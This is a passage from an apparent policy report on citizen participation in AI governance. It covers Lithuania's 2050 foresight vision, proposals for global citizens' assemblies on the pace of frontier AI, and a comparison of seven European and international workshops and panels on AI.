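Lithuania tried to involve citizens more often. A 2020 law requires the government to base its long-term strategy on foresight and to submit it to parliament for approval. A small drafting group with staff from the Office of the Government, the think tank STRATA and the office of parliament's Committee for the Future prepared the strategy. Lietuvos Respublikos Vyriausybė's *Projekto aiškinamasis raštas*, the explanatory note that accompanied the draft to parliament, records more than 500 citizens at the project's events, along with 992 experts and "co-creators" (organisations that had offered to help). It also describes the order of work and shows who was involved at each stage.

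| Part of the work | Date | Who shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| Hopes for the country | November 2021 to February 2022 | Citizens at nine meetings in Lithuanian towns |
| Axes of the scenarios | March 2022 | Experts, by individual vote |
| Content of the scenarios | March to September 2022 | Experts in workshops and discussions; STRATA wrote the text |
| Identity, culture and the main initiatives | October 2022 | A council of 30 citizens, among others |
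| Vision and strategic ambitions | October and November 2022 | The drafting group, experts and the State Progress Council, an advisory body |
| Steps towards the ambitions | December 2022 to February 2023 | 102 experts, officials, council members and co-creators |
| Revision | December 2022 to May 2023 | 396 people in a public consultation, then ministries and organisations |

Vilnius University counted ten discussions with citizens rather than nine, probably because it included the one with Lithuanians living abroad.

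Between 60 and 100 experts from universities, business, the arts, civil society and government attended each of the three scenario workshops. At the first, in the weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they discussed more than a hundred factors. They then voted for the two that seemed both important and hard to predict: tension between democratic and authoritarian states, and whether Lithuanian education would make a breakthrough or stagnate. At the second workshop, participants examined what was pushing the country towards different futures or holding it back. At the third, they worked out what each scenario would mean for areas such as health and the economy.

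| | Education makes a breakthrough | Education stagnates |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy is strong | "North Star": representative and direct democracy flourish, and people keep looking for compromises | "Floundering": there is little progress, and democracy becomes a show |
| Democracy is weak | "Brave New World": skilled professionals promote science but restrict freedom for the sake of security | "Permafrost": outside pressure limits the country's independence, and the state restricts society |

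The titles are as loaded as those of CFG's scenarios. The experts did discuss AI, and compared the spread of advanced technology to a tectonic shift, but they did not choose AI as an axis, so the scenarios are little help in comparing a Lithuania that adopts advanced AI quickly with one that holds it back.

Citizens contributed at the beginning and commented at the end, while experts and officials did most of the work in between. Citizens, experts and organisations made 383 proposals for the strategic ambitions, from which the drafting group produced a first set of five. The citizens' influence therefore cannot be separated from everyone else's. In the workshops on how to achieve the ambitions, experts used "citizen personas", invented characters based on the earlier meetings, to consider the perspectives of different social groups. Using personas is better than forgetting about citizens,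 but it gives citizens no chance to correct an expert's misunderstanding.

The public consultation had a more visible effect. Afterwards, the drafters changed the vision's slogan and gave more space to education, culture and population. But the 396 participants had chosen to take part, and the last formal round, which allowed ten working days for comments, received them from 12 ministries and only three citizens.

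### What became of the Lithuanian vision

Parliament approved the vision in December 2023. A late draft of its resolution, Lietuvos Respublikos Seimas' *Dėl Valstybės pažangos strategijos „Lietuvos ateities vizija „Lietuva 2050“ patvirtinimo* (2023), repealed the previous strategy, Lithuania 2030, but only "proposed" further steps to the government. Urba (2024), in *Aspects of the Treatment of Culture and it's Critique*, argues that the new strategy has the same gaps as the old one and that, given its quality, Lithuania should discuss how it makes its strategies.

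Lietuvos Respublikos Seimas' *Pasiūlymas dėl Seimo nutarimo* (2023), a proposed amendment, also pointed out that this was the second national strategy approved under a prime minister from the same party. It asked for a review after the 2024 election so that the vision would reflect a wider range of parties. The election brought in a different government, but it kept the vision and turned to how ministers should account for progress.

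At first they had to do so every year. In December 2025, the government proposed a short monitoring report each year and a full report once per parliamentary term, with the first full report due on 5 June 2028. The reasons in Lietuvos Respublikos Vyriausybė's *Projektų aiškinamasis raštas* (2025) are fairly persuasive. By the annual deadline in April, the previous year's figures were missing for 135 of the 486 indicators in the national plan, and social change is usually too slow to measure from one year to the next. The whole parliament would debate the full report, with the Committee for the Future taking the lead. The draft resolution in the same package, Lietuvos Respublikos Seimas' *Dėl Lietuvos Respublikos Seimo 2023 m. gruodžio 23 d. nutarimo Nr. XIV-2466* (2025), would still allow the State Progress Council to recommend revising the vision early.

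The change has probably taken effect, because the government's latest annual report, Lietuvos Respublikos Vyriausybė's *2025 m. pagrindinių rezultatų valstybės veiklos srityse ataskaita*, uses the name the proposal introduced. Since April 2026, anyone has also been able to follow the vision's indicators on a public website, according to the State Data Agency's *LT2050 Dashboard Has Been Presented* (2026).

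The vision's effect on spending is harder to establish. The vision has no separate budget, and the government pays for it mainly through the National Progress Plan for 2021–2030. *Metinė nacionalinio pažangos plano įgyvendinimo ataskaita už 2025 metus* (2026), the finance ministry's report on that plan, shows that Lithuania budgeted €3.9 billion for the plan's development measures in 2025 and spent €2.7 billion. But the plan is older than the vision, and 38% of the money spent came from Lithuania's programme under the EU's recovery fund. Much of this spending would no doubt have happened without the vision. Showing an effect would require finding measures that the government added, dropped or changed because of the vision.

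Lithuania 2050 has a firm place in law, regular monitoring and a future debate in parliament, which is more than most participatory exercises achieve. But a citizen who attended one of the nine meetings still cannot find out what happened to her suggestion.

### When the government does not make the decision

Finland and Lithuania both assume that the government can carry out what the public asks for. With advanced AI, that is only partly true.

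| Decision | Who can take it | What a workshop's organisers can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the benefits agency uses AI | The ministry | The minister's answer, with a date and a budget |
| Which AI systems companies may sell in Europe | EU institutions, with national regulators | A written statement of what the government will argue for in Brussels |
| How fast companies build more capable systems | The companies, and above all the American and Chinese governments | A published reply from each company, and the government's support in international talks |

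A workshop on the benefits agency can lead to a contract change within months, but for a workshop in Vilnius on the pace of AI development, there is no obvious body to respond. An organiser who confuses the two will promise too much.

The other problem is that the process is slow. The Finnish ministries published their analysis of the drivers of change in November 2024, and Parliament answered the resulting report 18 months later. Lithuania's first full progress report is due in June 2028. If the forecasters who revised their estimates in November 2026 are right, AI may already have replaced the best human AI researchers by then.

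One way to gain time is to agree on limits beforehand. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits on what officials may do in emergencies that leave no time to deliberate, and could later review whether they had acted legitimately. For example, participants could agree that the minister must suspend automated benefit decisions if wrong refusals exceed 6 in 100. The ministry could then act within a day because participants would already have spent a weekend considering the decision.

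### An assembly on the pace of frontier AI

Some people want citizens to deliberate on decisions that no European ministry can take. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, call for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both national governments and the companies building the most capable systems (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026).

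Company leaders themselves say that AI development is moving too fast. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace and promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and made the same promise. But each company fears that its rivals won't slow down, and the American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. American companies and officials then cite the race with China to argue against binding rules at home.

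Landemore and Tang compare both races to a "stag hunt", a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everybody stays at their post. Each could leave to catch a hare, which is a poor meal but a certain one. No hunter prefers the hare, and a hunter goes after it only if he expects the others to leave. Invented payoffs for one company or country show how this works:

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
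|---|---|---|
| You slow down | 4 | 0 |
| You race | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing down is therefore better when *p* is above two thirds. Nobody has to force the players to slow down if each has good reason to trust the other.

In this argument, trust requires a way to check what companies are doing and someone every side believes to report the results. Outside evaluators can do the checking, but if companies hire them and define the levels of risk themselves, a rival has little reason to believe the result, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang therefore want a body that belongs to neither side.

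The argument depends heavily on one number in the table. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and no amount of trust would help. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests that he sees the payoffs roughly that way. Landemore and Tang think that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. An assembly cannot settle who is right, because the question is partly technical. But it could say how much risk people would accept for a lead, and evaluators could then test whether a company had exceeded that level.

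A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had proposed a wider process in three stages:

1. AI systems consult people around the world about what AI should and should never do, and produce a first draft within months, with results by region.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums. A global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, then confirms, changes or replaces the earlier text.

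The first stage would use the platforms of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, because nobody else can reach so many people so quickly. This is hard to reconcile with the independence that Landemore and Tang demanded in September. It would also leave out people who avoid chatbots. Landemore admits that the resulting text would have limited legitimacy, and that AI models tend to compress the world's moral diversity. She treats it as a stopgap in case there is no time for anything better.

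### A citizens' track in UN talks

Citizens' Track on AI has a more modest aim. It campaigns for community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance, particularly the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Connected by Data, the British organisation behind the People's Panel on AI, is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026 and published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue at the end of that month. In September it held workshops, online and in the United States, to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies.

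The campaign wants to give citizens a place in talks that governments already hold, whereas Landemore and Tang want a body outside governments' control. A place in the talks is easier to get and gives participants a definite audience. But governments still control the agenda, and they can agree on nothing or leave the companies alone.

### Mandate and enforcement

Critics can fairly ask who authorised a few hundred people to speak for humanity. Being chosen by civic lottery does not give participants authority over anyone else, even if everyone on the list had a known chance of being invited. A global lottery also has to work in countries where people may not be free to criticise their government's AI policy.

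One reply is that the people who now decide have no better mandate. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to choose which harms the world should accept, and that a handful of executives and officials make such decisions in private. This is a strong complaint about the present arrangement, but it doesn't show that an assembly would have a mandate. Landemore replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. That is true, but the correction often took more than a century.

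The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* observes that the ideas of random selection and deliberation have inspired AI companies to fund research on democracy, and argues for a broader research agenda. A company may well prefer an assembly whose advice it can ignore to a parliament that can fine it, so organisers should not take a company's enthusiasm for assemblies as a sign that it will follow their recommendations.

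Enforcement is the harder problem. Hendrix compares five American polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, and the administration still rejected a slowdown. The questions differed, and Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of what people think of particular proposals. An assembly could make the demand more precise. But a government that will not act on the opinion of most of its voters is unlikely to obey an assembly of a few hundred people.

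Landemore does not expect anyone to enforce the result in court. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke and which countries damage their reputations by violating. Those who refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or to favourable supplies of chips. The declaration did become very influential without being a treaty, but governments adopted it themselves, in 1948, and the treaties that turned much of it into binding law did not come into force until 1976. Decisions about AI may not be able to wait 28 years. Only governments and companies can withhold chips, so the assembly would also need help from the bodies it is supposed to be independent of.

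### Should a workshop or assembly bind a parliament?

National organisers face the same question on a smaller scale. If parliament can ignore a workshop's result, why not require parliament to carry it out?

The main objection is accountability, since voters can't remove panel members for a bad decision as they can a member of parliament. A panel also considers one subject at a time, so it can recommend hiring 500 more officials to check AI decisions without having to say which hospital or school will get less money.

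A binding panel could also reach the wrong decision by chance. Suppose 55% of the population would support a proposal after proper deliberation. Even if organisers draw 40 people purely at random, about one panel in five will have a majority against it, and Parliament would then have to reject something that most people would have wanted. Self-selection and a badly framed question would make such mistakes more likely. Binding force would also give companies a much stronger reason to influence the organisers, the witnesses and the members.

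Supporters of making participants' proposals binding can cite France's citizens' convention on the climate. President Macron promised that its proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The convention made 149 proposals in 2020. Macron rejected three immediately, parliament weakened others, and a planned referendum on the constitution never took place because the two chambers could not agree on the wording. People who hear about such outcomes have less reason to accept the next invitation, which makes it harder to select participants.

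The French case is a better argument against vague promises than for binding results. Parliament had the right to change the proposals, but the president had led participants to expect that it would not. A government can commit to a procedure while staying free to decide on the substance. If the question is important enough to bind parliament, the Irish solution is better, because the whole electorate makes the final decision.

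For the workshop on disability benefit, the minister could sign a promise like this one before the invitations go out:

> Within 60 days of the workshop, I will publish an answer to every proposal and minority statement. For each, I will say whether I accept it, accept part of it or reject it, and why. For everything I accept, I will name an official, a date and the source of the money. The parliamentary committee on social affairs has agreed to debate my answer and to hear four participants. If a proposal concerns a company, I will ask the company for a written reply within 30 days and publish it, or report that none came. After one year, I will write to all participants about what has happened.

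If the minister will not sign, the team should tell people so in the invitation, or spend the money on something else.

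## What workshops and panels on AI have produced so far

Outsiders can judge at least seven workshops and panels on AI, held in 2024 and 2025, from what their organisers have published. Only one used the full foresight model, with scenarios first and then a vision, and there is no evidence that any ordinary citizens attended it. The citizens' panels in Belgium and Switzerland used no scenarios, and the rest used short stories, invented characters or "what if" questions.

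### Four scenarios of AI at work and one ideal vision

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) advises the EU institutions, and its members come from employers' organisations, trade unions and other civil society groups. In 2024, while preparing an opinion on AI at work, it held two workshops using a foresight method from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. According to the EESC's *Outcome of Foresight workshops*, the first, on 27 June, produced four scenarios, and the second, on 26 September, produced an "ideal vision" for 2035.

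It is hard to establish who took part in the EESC's workshops. The EESC explains on its page that the method engages "stakeholders", but it lists no participants. The best evidence is in the minutes of the January 2025 plenary session, the EESC's *Pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2025). Franca Salis-Madinier, who drafted the opinion, said there that the preparation had included two foresight workshops and about 40 experts. The minutes do not record how many of the 40 attended the workshops, who chose them or how many spoke for employers. The exercise therefore counts as expert and stakeholder foresight. The Scientific Advice Mechanism's *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024) describes another workshop of this kind, in which 27 scientists, experts and other specialists discussed what AI could do for science by 2035.

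The opinion also began as a proposal from one side, the EESC's workers' group, about the role of trade unions in preventing and minimising AI's negative effects. The EESC later merged this proposal with a request from the Polish government, which had asked about AI's potential as well as its risks.

The EESC's *The future of AI in the world of work* presents four scenarios that vary in how tense international relations are and how far society accepts AI.

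| | High social acceptance of AI | Low social acceptance of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low geopolitical tension | "Artificial Intelligence for all": countries agree on minimum standards, workers help to design AI systems, and there may be a universal basic income | "AI in spite of us": large companies steer governments, a small elite with AI skills prospers, and governments use AI to suppress unrest |
| High geopolitical tension | "AI for us": people work fewer hours for the same income, but surveillance spreads and the climate is no longer a priority | "AI for the few": fear and strict regulation hold AI back in Europe, employers and workers distrust one another, and unemployment rises |

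Social acceptance is a poor axis for finding out what people want, because whether they accept AI is one of the things a workshop should discover. The scenarios also make distrust look like a mistake. In "AI for the few", fear of AI leads governments and companies to spend less on training, and people lose their jobs as a result. None of the four stories shows a country that turned down some uses of AI and did well. The closest example is a group of communities in "AI in spite of us" whose members learn other skills and value solidarity, but they live on the margins of society. A trade unionist who thought that no warehouse should let software supervise people would have found no future in which refusing it turned out well. The futures with high acceptance do have drawbacks too, including mental exhaustion at work.

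The second workshop produced the EESC's two-page *An ideal vision of AI in the world of work* (2024), in which AI has by 2035 become a "trusted workplace partner" that takes over repetitive and physically demanding tasks. People still decide on dismissals and disciplinary measures, the rules forbid using AI for surveillance, and "a shared vision between employers and workers" ensures that AI serves the common good.

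Four months later, the employers and workers in the EESC disagreed about what to do next. The draft opinion called for a new EU legal instrument on AI at work. Twenty-two members tabled a counter-opinion, arguing that the EU already had 116 pieces of digital legislation and that more rules would discourage investment. The EESC rejected the counter-opinion by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions, and adopted the opinion by 142 to 103, with 14 abstentions.

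The ideal vision had passed over this dispute by calling for social dialogue "based on an effective legislative framework", which an employer can take to mean the present laws and a trade unionist can take to mean laws that the EU has yet to pass. The vision did record some real agreement, since the opinion and the counter-opinion both say humans should stay in control. But a minister who read only the vision would have expected employers to support new legislation, which they opposed. Asking participants in September which laws would have to change by 2027 would probably have revealed the disagreement.

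The EESC's exercise had the best official follow-up of the seven, at least formally. The Commission's employment department replied in writing, as the EESC's *SOC/803 Follow-up from the Commission* shows. Such replies are routine, and their standard form covers only the points of an opinion that the Commission considers essential. The EESC also presented the opinion at a conference with the International Labour Organization and at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The EESC reports that a member of the employers' group also set out the counter-opinion at the side event.

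It is much less clear that the workshops changed any policy. The day after the vote, Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights and skills, told the EESC that she was determined to push for new legislation on AI at work, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence at work*. But her mission letter, which the counter-opinion quotes, had already asked her for an initiative on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and monitor workers. She would very likely have made the same promise without the workshops. In March 2026 the Commission answered a request from the European Parliament for EU action on the subject but kept its intentions vague, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*. When the EESC raised AI at work again that month, the Commission referred to the same answer, according to its *Quality in employment and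 working conditions* (2026).

### Sixty Belgians and nine messages

Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024. The presidency's report, *A citizens' view of artificial intelligence within the EU*, describes the selection in unusual detail. The organisers sent 16,200 letters to people in a commercial database that covers three million residents, about a quarter of the population. They received 1,170 acceptances (7.2%), well above the usual rate for such panels, and drew 60 members by lot.

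People in difficult circumstances volunteer less often, so the organisers sent them half the letters. They also aimed to give a third of the seats to people aged 16 to 24. Members received €320, and the organisers arranged childcare, paid for hotels for people who lived far away and telephoned everyone they had drawn. All 60 members came to the first weekend, and only three dropped out before the end. These measures are worth copying for any ministry that worries about absences.

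The panel still somewhat overrepresented people with a higher education, who made up 47% of members against a target of 41%. People who had not finished upper secondary school made up 17%, against a target of 22%. The quotas did not cover attitudes to AI.

The panel met for three weekends and read no scenarios. On the first weekend, members watched demonstrations of AI in 15 areas, including health, defence and job placement. The organisers avoided an opening lecture on AI because it would have framed the discussion, and asked speakers to respond to points that members had raised. They asked the panel for a vision of how AI should develop rather than technical recommendations, which would soon have dated. These are good reasons, but demonstrations also frame a discussion, because they show what AI can do now, not what it may do later.

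The panel produced nine messages. Their titles are rather bland, such as "help people without replacing them" and "invest in current and future generations", but the text beneath them is better. Members wanted employers to put the time that AI saves into human contact and better work, not staff cuts, and thought a tax on robots might pay for retraining. They wanted pupils to be allowed, but not required, to use AI. In medicine, they wanted a person to make the final decision, because people can be held accountable. In defence, they could "accept the idea of a decision by a machine" as long as people controlled the data behind it and answered for the result. That distinction is more useful to a ministry than the title "human in the loop". Still, the panel didn't say in any of the messages how much it would pay, or how much longer it would wait, for a human decision.

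Members voted on each message, and almost all approved every one. The report prints the reasons of those who didn't. One member thought the panel knew too little about the economy to say anything about it yet. Another agreed with the message on human control but abstained because he had found it hard to take part in the debate.

The organisers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and end, with answers from 1 to 5. Average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The fall in concern about jobs is puzzling because the panel warns in its first message of rising unemployment, lost pay and people who cannot retrain. Perhaps members thought that governments could manage these risks, or perhaps a worried minority wrote the warnings and the rest did not mind, but the averages are not enough to tell.

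On 25 May 2024 the members presented their work to officials. The prime minister thanked them and said that it was "up to us to continue the work", and a vice-president of the European Commission sent a message praising their effort. In the account of the day, the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, nobody accepts or rejects any of the panel's own messages. A proper answer would have been difficult anyway, because the presidency had recently concluded the negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and had only five weeks left. Belgium was also two weeks away from a federal election.

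### Three stories about Norwegian public services

The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen Workshop* (2025) is the citizen exercise closest to the Danish model. The Board wrote three stories about public services that do not yet exist: a digital companion for pregnant women, a personal AI psychologist, and software that predicts which young people will need help. It then invited 26 randomly selected citizens to discuss the stories in five groups and fill in a survey.

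Everyone read the same stories, so their reactions to the different services can be compared. The Norwegian Board of Technology found a basically positive attitude to AI, but two of the eight pieces of advice to the authorities were to "be cautious with predictive analytics" and to "start where the consequences are small". An official choosing between a booking assistant and a system that flags troubled teenagers can act on that advice. Participants also wanted the authorities to strengthen services with the resources that AI frees, much as the Belgians did.

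Each story presented one service, so participants could attach conditions to the AI psychologist but had no alternative to compare it with, such as more human psychologists at a known cost. The Board's own staff wrote the stories and moderated all five groups, though it could easily have brought in a few outside moderators. The Board published the advice without reporting any reply from the authorities.

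### The Swiss assembly's proposals

The Swiss citizens' assembly on AI, whose 40 members EPFL chose by lot, also worked without scenarios. On the first day, members heard a talk by Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center on AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs and Swiss projects, then questioned two members of the national parliament. By the fourth day, they had approved 20 proposals under five headings, according to the EPFL AI Center. These included a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI permanently eliminates jobs, a label for human creations, and a right for authors to keep their work out of AI systems.

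The members also proposed securing long-term funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. EPFL had organised the assembly, helped to pay for it and supplied its main speaker. There is no sign that anyone pushed the idea. Members rated the neutrality of the EPFL team at 9.8 out of 11, and in the survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. The members might well have made the same proposal at a workshop in a town hall. Nobody can check that now, but a main speaker from outside EPFL would have removed the doubt.

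No official had promised a reply. The organisers call the proposals a working basis and intend to explore how they can enter political debate.

### The British public's forecasts

*AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports on a dialogue that the research company Ipsos ran for the British government. A recruitment agency found 45 people from a wide range of backgrounds, who met online five times over four weeks, for 13.5 hours in all. They discussed six areas, including health care, education and travel. For each area, they learned about current AI and a fictional character who used it, then considered which skills people would need in two, five and ten years. The meetings took place between May and September 2024, but the government published the report in January 2026.

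Ipsos wrote six draft scenarios, one for each area, from the workshop discussions rather than preparing them beforehand. It planned seven workshops at which employers and others would revise the drafts. This lets the public shape the scenarios first, which is rare, but leaves the final version to stakeholders.

The dialogue also asked lay people for forecasts, which they are least able to supply. Participants expected little change in home devices within two years. Some suggested that AI might answer e-mails without supervision in five years, and they thought home assistants would hold human-like conversations in ten. Chatbots could already hold such conversations when the participants met. The draft scenarios are therefore a poor guide to 2034, but they do show how participants understood AI in 2024.

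The participants' conditions for accepting AI are less dated. They wanted to know when they were dealing with AI, to be able to refuse it, and to have a human who could switch it off. In the last session, they chose which measures to fund from an imagined budget, probably as close as any of the seven exercises came to a real trade-off. The report states that its findings do not represent government policy, and it contains no official response.

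### Two technologies in six countries, and agents made of Lego

Two university projects tried more inventive methods. One, described by Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags in *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures*, held one-day dialogues with 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia. The organisers approached some groups directly, let others sign up, and then balanced the tables by gender, age and knowledge of AI. Each table discussed either generative AI, which produces text and images, or technology that recognises and analyses faces.

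After trying out the technology, the participants at a table chose a "what if" question, such as what would happen if the police used facial recognition as a standard tool. They mapped the direct and indirect consequences, with cards to remind them of risks from the academic literature, and voted on which mattered most. Then they described a desirable future and worked backwards to the measures that would lead there. This method, known as backcasting, makes it harder to write a story in which the problem has disappeared without explanation.

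At the end, 96% to 100% of participants in the generative AI groups, depending on the country, thought the technology could be part of a desirable future. For facial technology the range was 75% to 100%. These answers were conditional on suitable requirements and measures, and hardly anyone will reject a technology if they are promised that its problems will be solved. The differences between countries are more interesting, because all participants followed the same procedure. Indian and German participants were more critical of facial technology than Bolivian, Nigerian and Japanese ones. But recruitment depended partly on who signed up, so this may reflect who volunteered rather than differences between the countries.

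Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026), in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, held two small workshops in Southampton for members of the public, with 8 and 6 participants, and a third for 43 officials, experts and people from industry and non-profit organisations. The lay participants, who included priests, students and retired people, completed stories that began with something extraordinary or something awful that an AI agent had done. They then built models of agents from Lego, modelling clay and scrap paper. The third group placed the 14 models on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 and judged whether they would work. None of their makers was there to explain them, and Schneiders and colleagues now think that the same participants should stay for the whole process. They also acknowledge that they influenced the workshops, as computer scientists who chose what to tell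 participants about AI, and that they do not consider themselves objective.

### The seven exercises compared

| Exercise | Participants and recruitment | Scenarios | Output | Official reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EESC, 2024 | About 40 experts involved in the opinion; selection not explained | Four, for 2035 | One ideal vision, then an opinion | Written follow-up from the Commission |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 citizens, by civic lottery | None; 15 demonstrations | Nine messages | Speeches at a closing event |
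| United Kingdom, 2024 | 45 people, through an agency | None at the start; invented characters | Six draft scenarios and ideas for policy | None reported |
| Six countries, 2024 | 284 people, partly approached and partly self-selected | "What if" questions on two technologies | Desirable futures and measures | None reported |
| Southampton, 2024–2025 | 14 members of the public, then 43 stakeholders | Opening lines of stories | 14 models of AI agents | None reported; officials judged the models |
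| Norway, 2025 | 26 citizens, randomly selected | Three case stories | Eight pieces of advice | None reported |
| Switzerland, 2025 | 40 citizens, by civic lottery | None; talks by experts | 20 proposals | None promised |

Of the exercises in the table, the EESC's had the fullest scenarios and was the only one to receive a written reply from the body it was advising, but it apparently included no ordinary citizens. The two panels with the best recruitment did not give their members a common set of futures to compare, and they received no reply to individual points.

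### Whether anyone discussed advanced AI

None of the seven organisers asked participants to suppose that AI could match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work. The EESC went furthest, with scenarios in which AI takes over many management tasks and governments may have to pay everyone a basic income. Yet even in "AI in spite of us", companies still need people skilled in AI, who compete worldwide for well-paid jobs. The Southampton participants imagined agents up to 2035, but each model had one particular use. The Belgian participants saw applications that existed in early 2024, then considered how AI should develop.

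Participants raised the subject without being asked. Some British participants wanted to be sure that robots would not take control of humankind. The Swiss members summed up their view as "good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on how far AI systems can decide for themselves. Participants in a workshop with a suitable scenario would therefore probably have plenty to discuss.

These exercises give a government almost no evidence on whether people would accept a pause in AI development, or a system that outperforms every official in the ministry. The science fiction workshop in Berlin does not provide it either, because the organisers assigned the mood of each story, and neither does the European Commission's session with characters from 2040, because the organisers wrote the characters.

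### What the exercises agree on

In every European exercise with a published set of conclusions, participants wanted people to keep an important role in decisions. The Norwegian participants were the most cautious, advising only that AI cannot always replace human professionals. Demands for fair access to AI and its benefits, and for education about AI, were almost as common. Belgian and Norwegian participants also wanted the time and money that AI saves to go into better services, and Swiss and British participants wanted a right to do without AI.

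One reason to be wary of treating these results as independent evidence of support for the same policy is that the participants chose to attend. Only 7.2% of the Belgians who received a letter volunteered, and only 2.5% of the Swiss. If people with certain opinions about AI are keener to attend in every country, all five panels will err in the same direction.

Second, participants heard similar things. The panel in Belgium attended a presentation of the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and its ninth message uses the experts' phrase "human in the loop". In the EESC, employers and trade unions who disagreed about nearly everything else both endorsed the principle of human control. An idea with such broad support is likely to appear in most briefings. Human control was also easy to endorse because no organiser gave participants figures for the expense, delays or errors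 it would involve.

The Swiss exercise allows a test, because 734 people answered a survey before anyone briefed them, and most of them did not want to attend. Of these respondents, 70% wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly and 12% disagreed. Fully 90% thought that AI systems should always make clear that the user is dealing with a machine. The survey has its own bias, since nine in ten people who received a letter did not answer. But it is possible to work out how different the silent majority would have to be. Respondents were 10.5% of those invited. For fewer than half of all the people invited to want strict regulation, support among those who did not answer would have to be below

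(50% − 0.105 × 70%) / 0.895 ≈ 48%,

which is 22 points lower than among respondents. For the rule about disclosing AI, the gap would have to be 45 points. A gap of 22 points is possible, and one of 45 is hard to believe. So the demand for transparency almost certainly reflects the wider public and not just the briefing, and the demand for regulation probably does.

The same survey shows that a common public concern can disappear during an assembly. Of the respondents, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and 59% were as concerned about job losses. Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy. The published shares imply that about 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, compared with about 17% for preventing unemployment and supporting workers. The assembly gave work one of its five headings, with four proposals,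 but addressed uncontrolled AI only in the preamble's remarks on AI's autonomy. Members may have changed their minds after hearing the evidence, or the subject may never have had a fair chance, since the speakers' listed topics included digital sovereignty, data security and open models but not the loss of control. A team can catch an omission like this by comparing its agenda with a survey beforehand.

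### Panels that like AI more than the public does

The exercises are least reliable as evidence of how people feel about AI overall. The Norwegian participants were positive, and the Belgian and Swiss members viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the beginning. Surveys find less favourable views. In Switzerland, 37% of respondents were positive about AI's effect on society and 31% negative, but strongly negative answers were more common than strongly positive ones. In five American polls from 2026, most adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

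The British project compared its dialogue with a survey of the general public. Only 21% of the public felt confident about using AI in daily life, whereas most of the 45 participants found AI tools easy to use. The chance that most of a random group of 45 would be that confident is less than 1 in 10,000, so luck does not explain the difference. Seaman and colleagues attribute it to different meanings of "skills". Participants thought about getting a tool to do what they wanted, while the survey also covered risks and privacy. That is plausible, but people who agree to spend 13.5 hours discussing AI on Zoom are also likely to be more comfortable with technology than average.

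Part of the apparent difference between Norwegian and Finnish views of AI comes from the labels given to participants. In September 2025, 6,429 Finns joined an open online discussion of AI in public services and voted on 194 statements, most of which other participants had written. According to Sitra's *Summary* of the results, the software sorted 59.1% of participants into an "AI-cautious" group and only 13.5% into an "AI-positive" one. But the cautious group wanted to proceed slowly and protect privacy, and the 26 "positive" Norwegians gave the authorities much the same advice. The Finnish discussion was not a representative survey either, because anyone could choose to take part.

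It is unclear why the Belgian and Swiss members warmed to AI. They had learned about it, but they had also spent several days in pleasant company with hosts interested in the subject, and then answered the hosts' questionnaire. Neither report compares them with similar people who did not attend but answered the same questions twice. Learning may not be the whole explanation, since surveys in the United States, Spain and Australia found that people who knew more about AI tended to like it less. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) used a more suitable method, a deliberative poll experiment, which measures people's opinions before and after they learn about a subject and discuss it.

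A ministry can get a rougher answer cheaply by also surveying the volunteers it did not select, as the researchers at Austria's Good Council did. A Danish ministry could take its questions from DDC's *Danskerne og kunstig intelligens i det offentlige* (2026), which covers people's trust in AI, their worries about it and how well they understand it.
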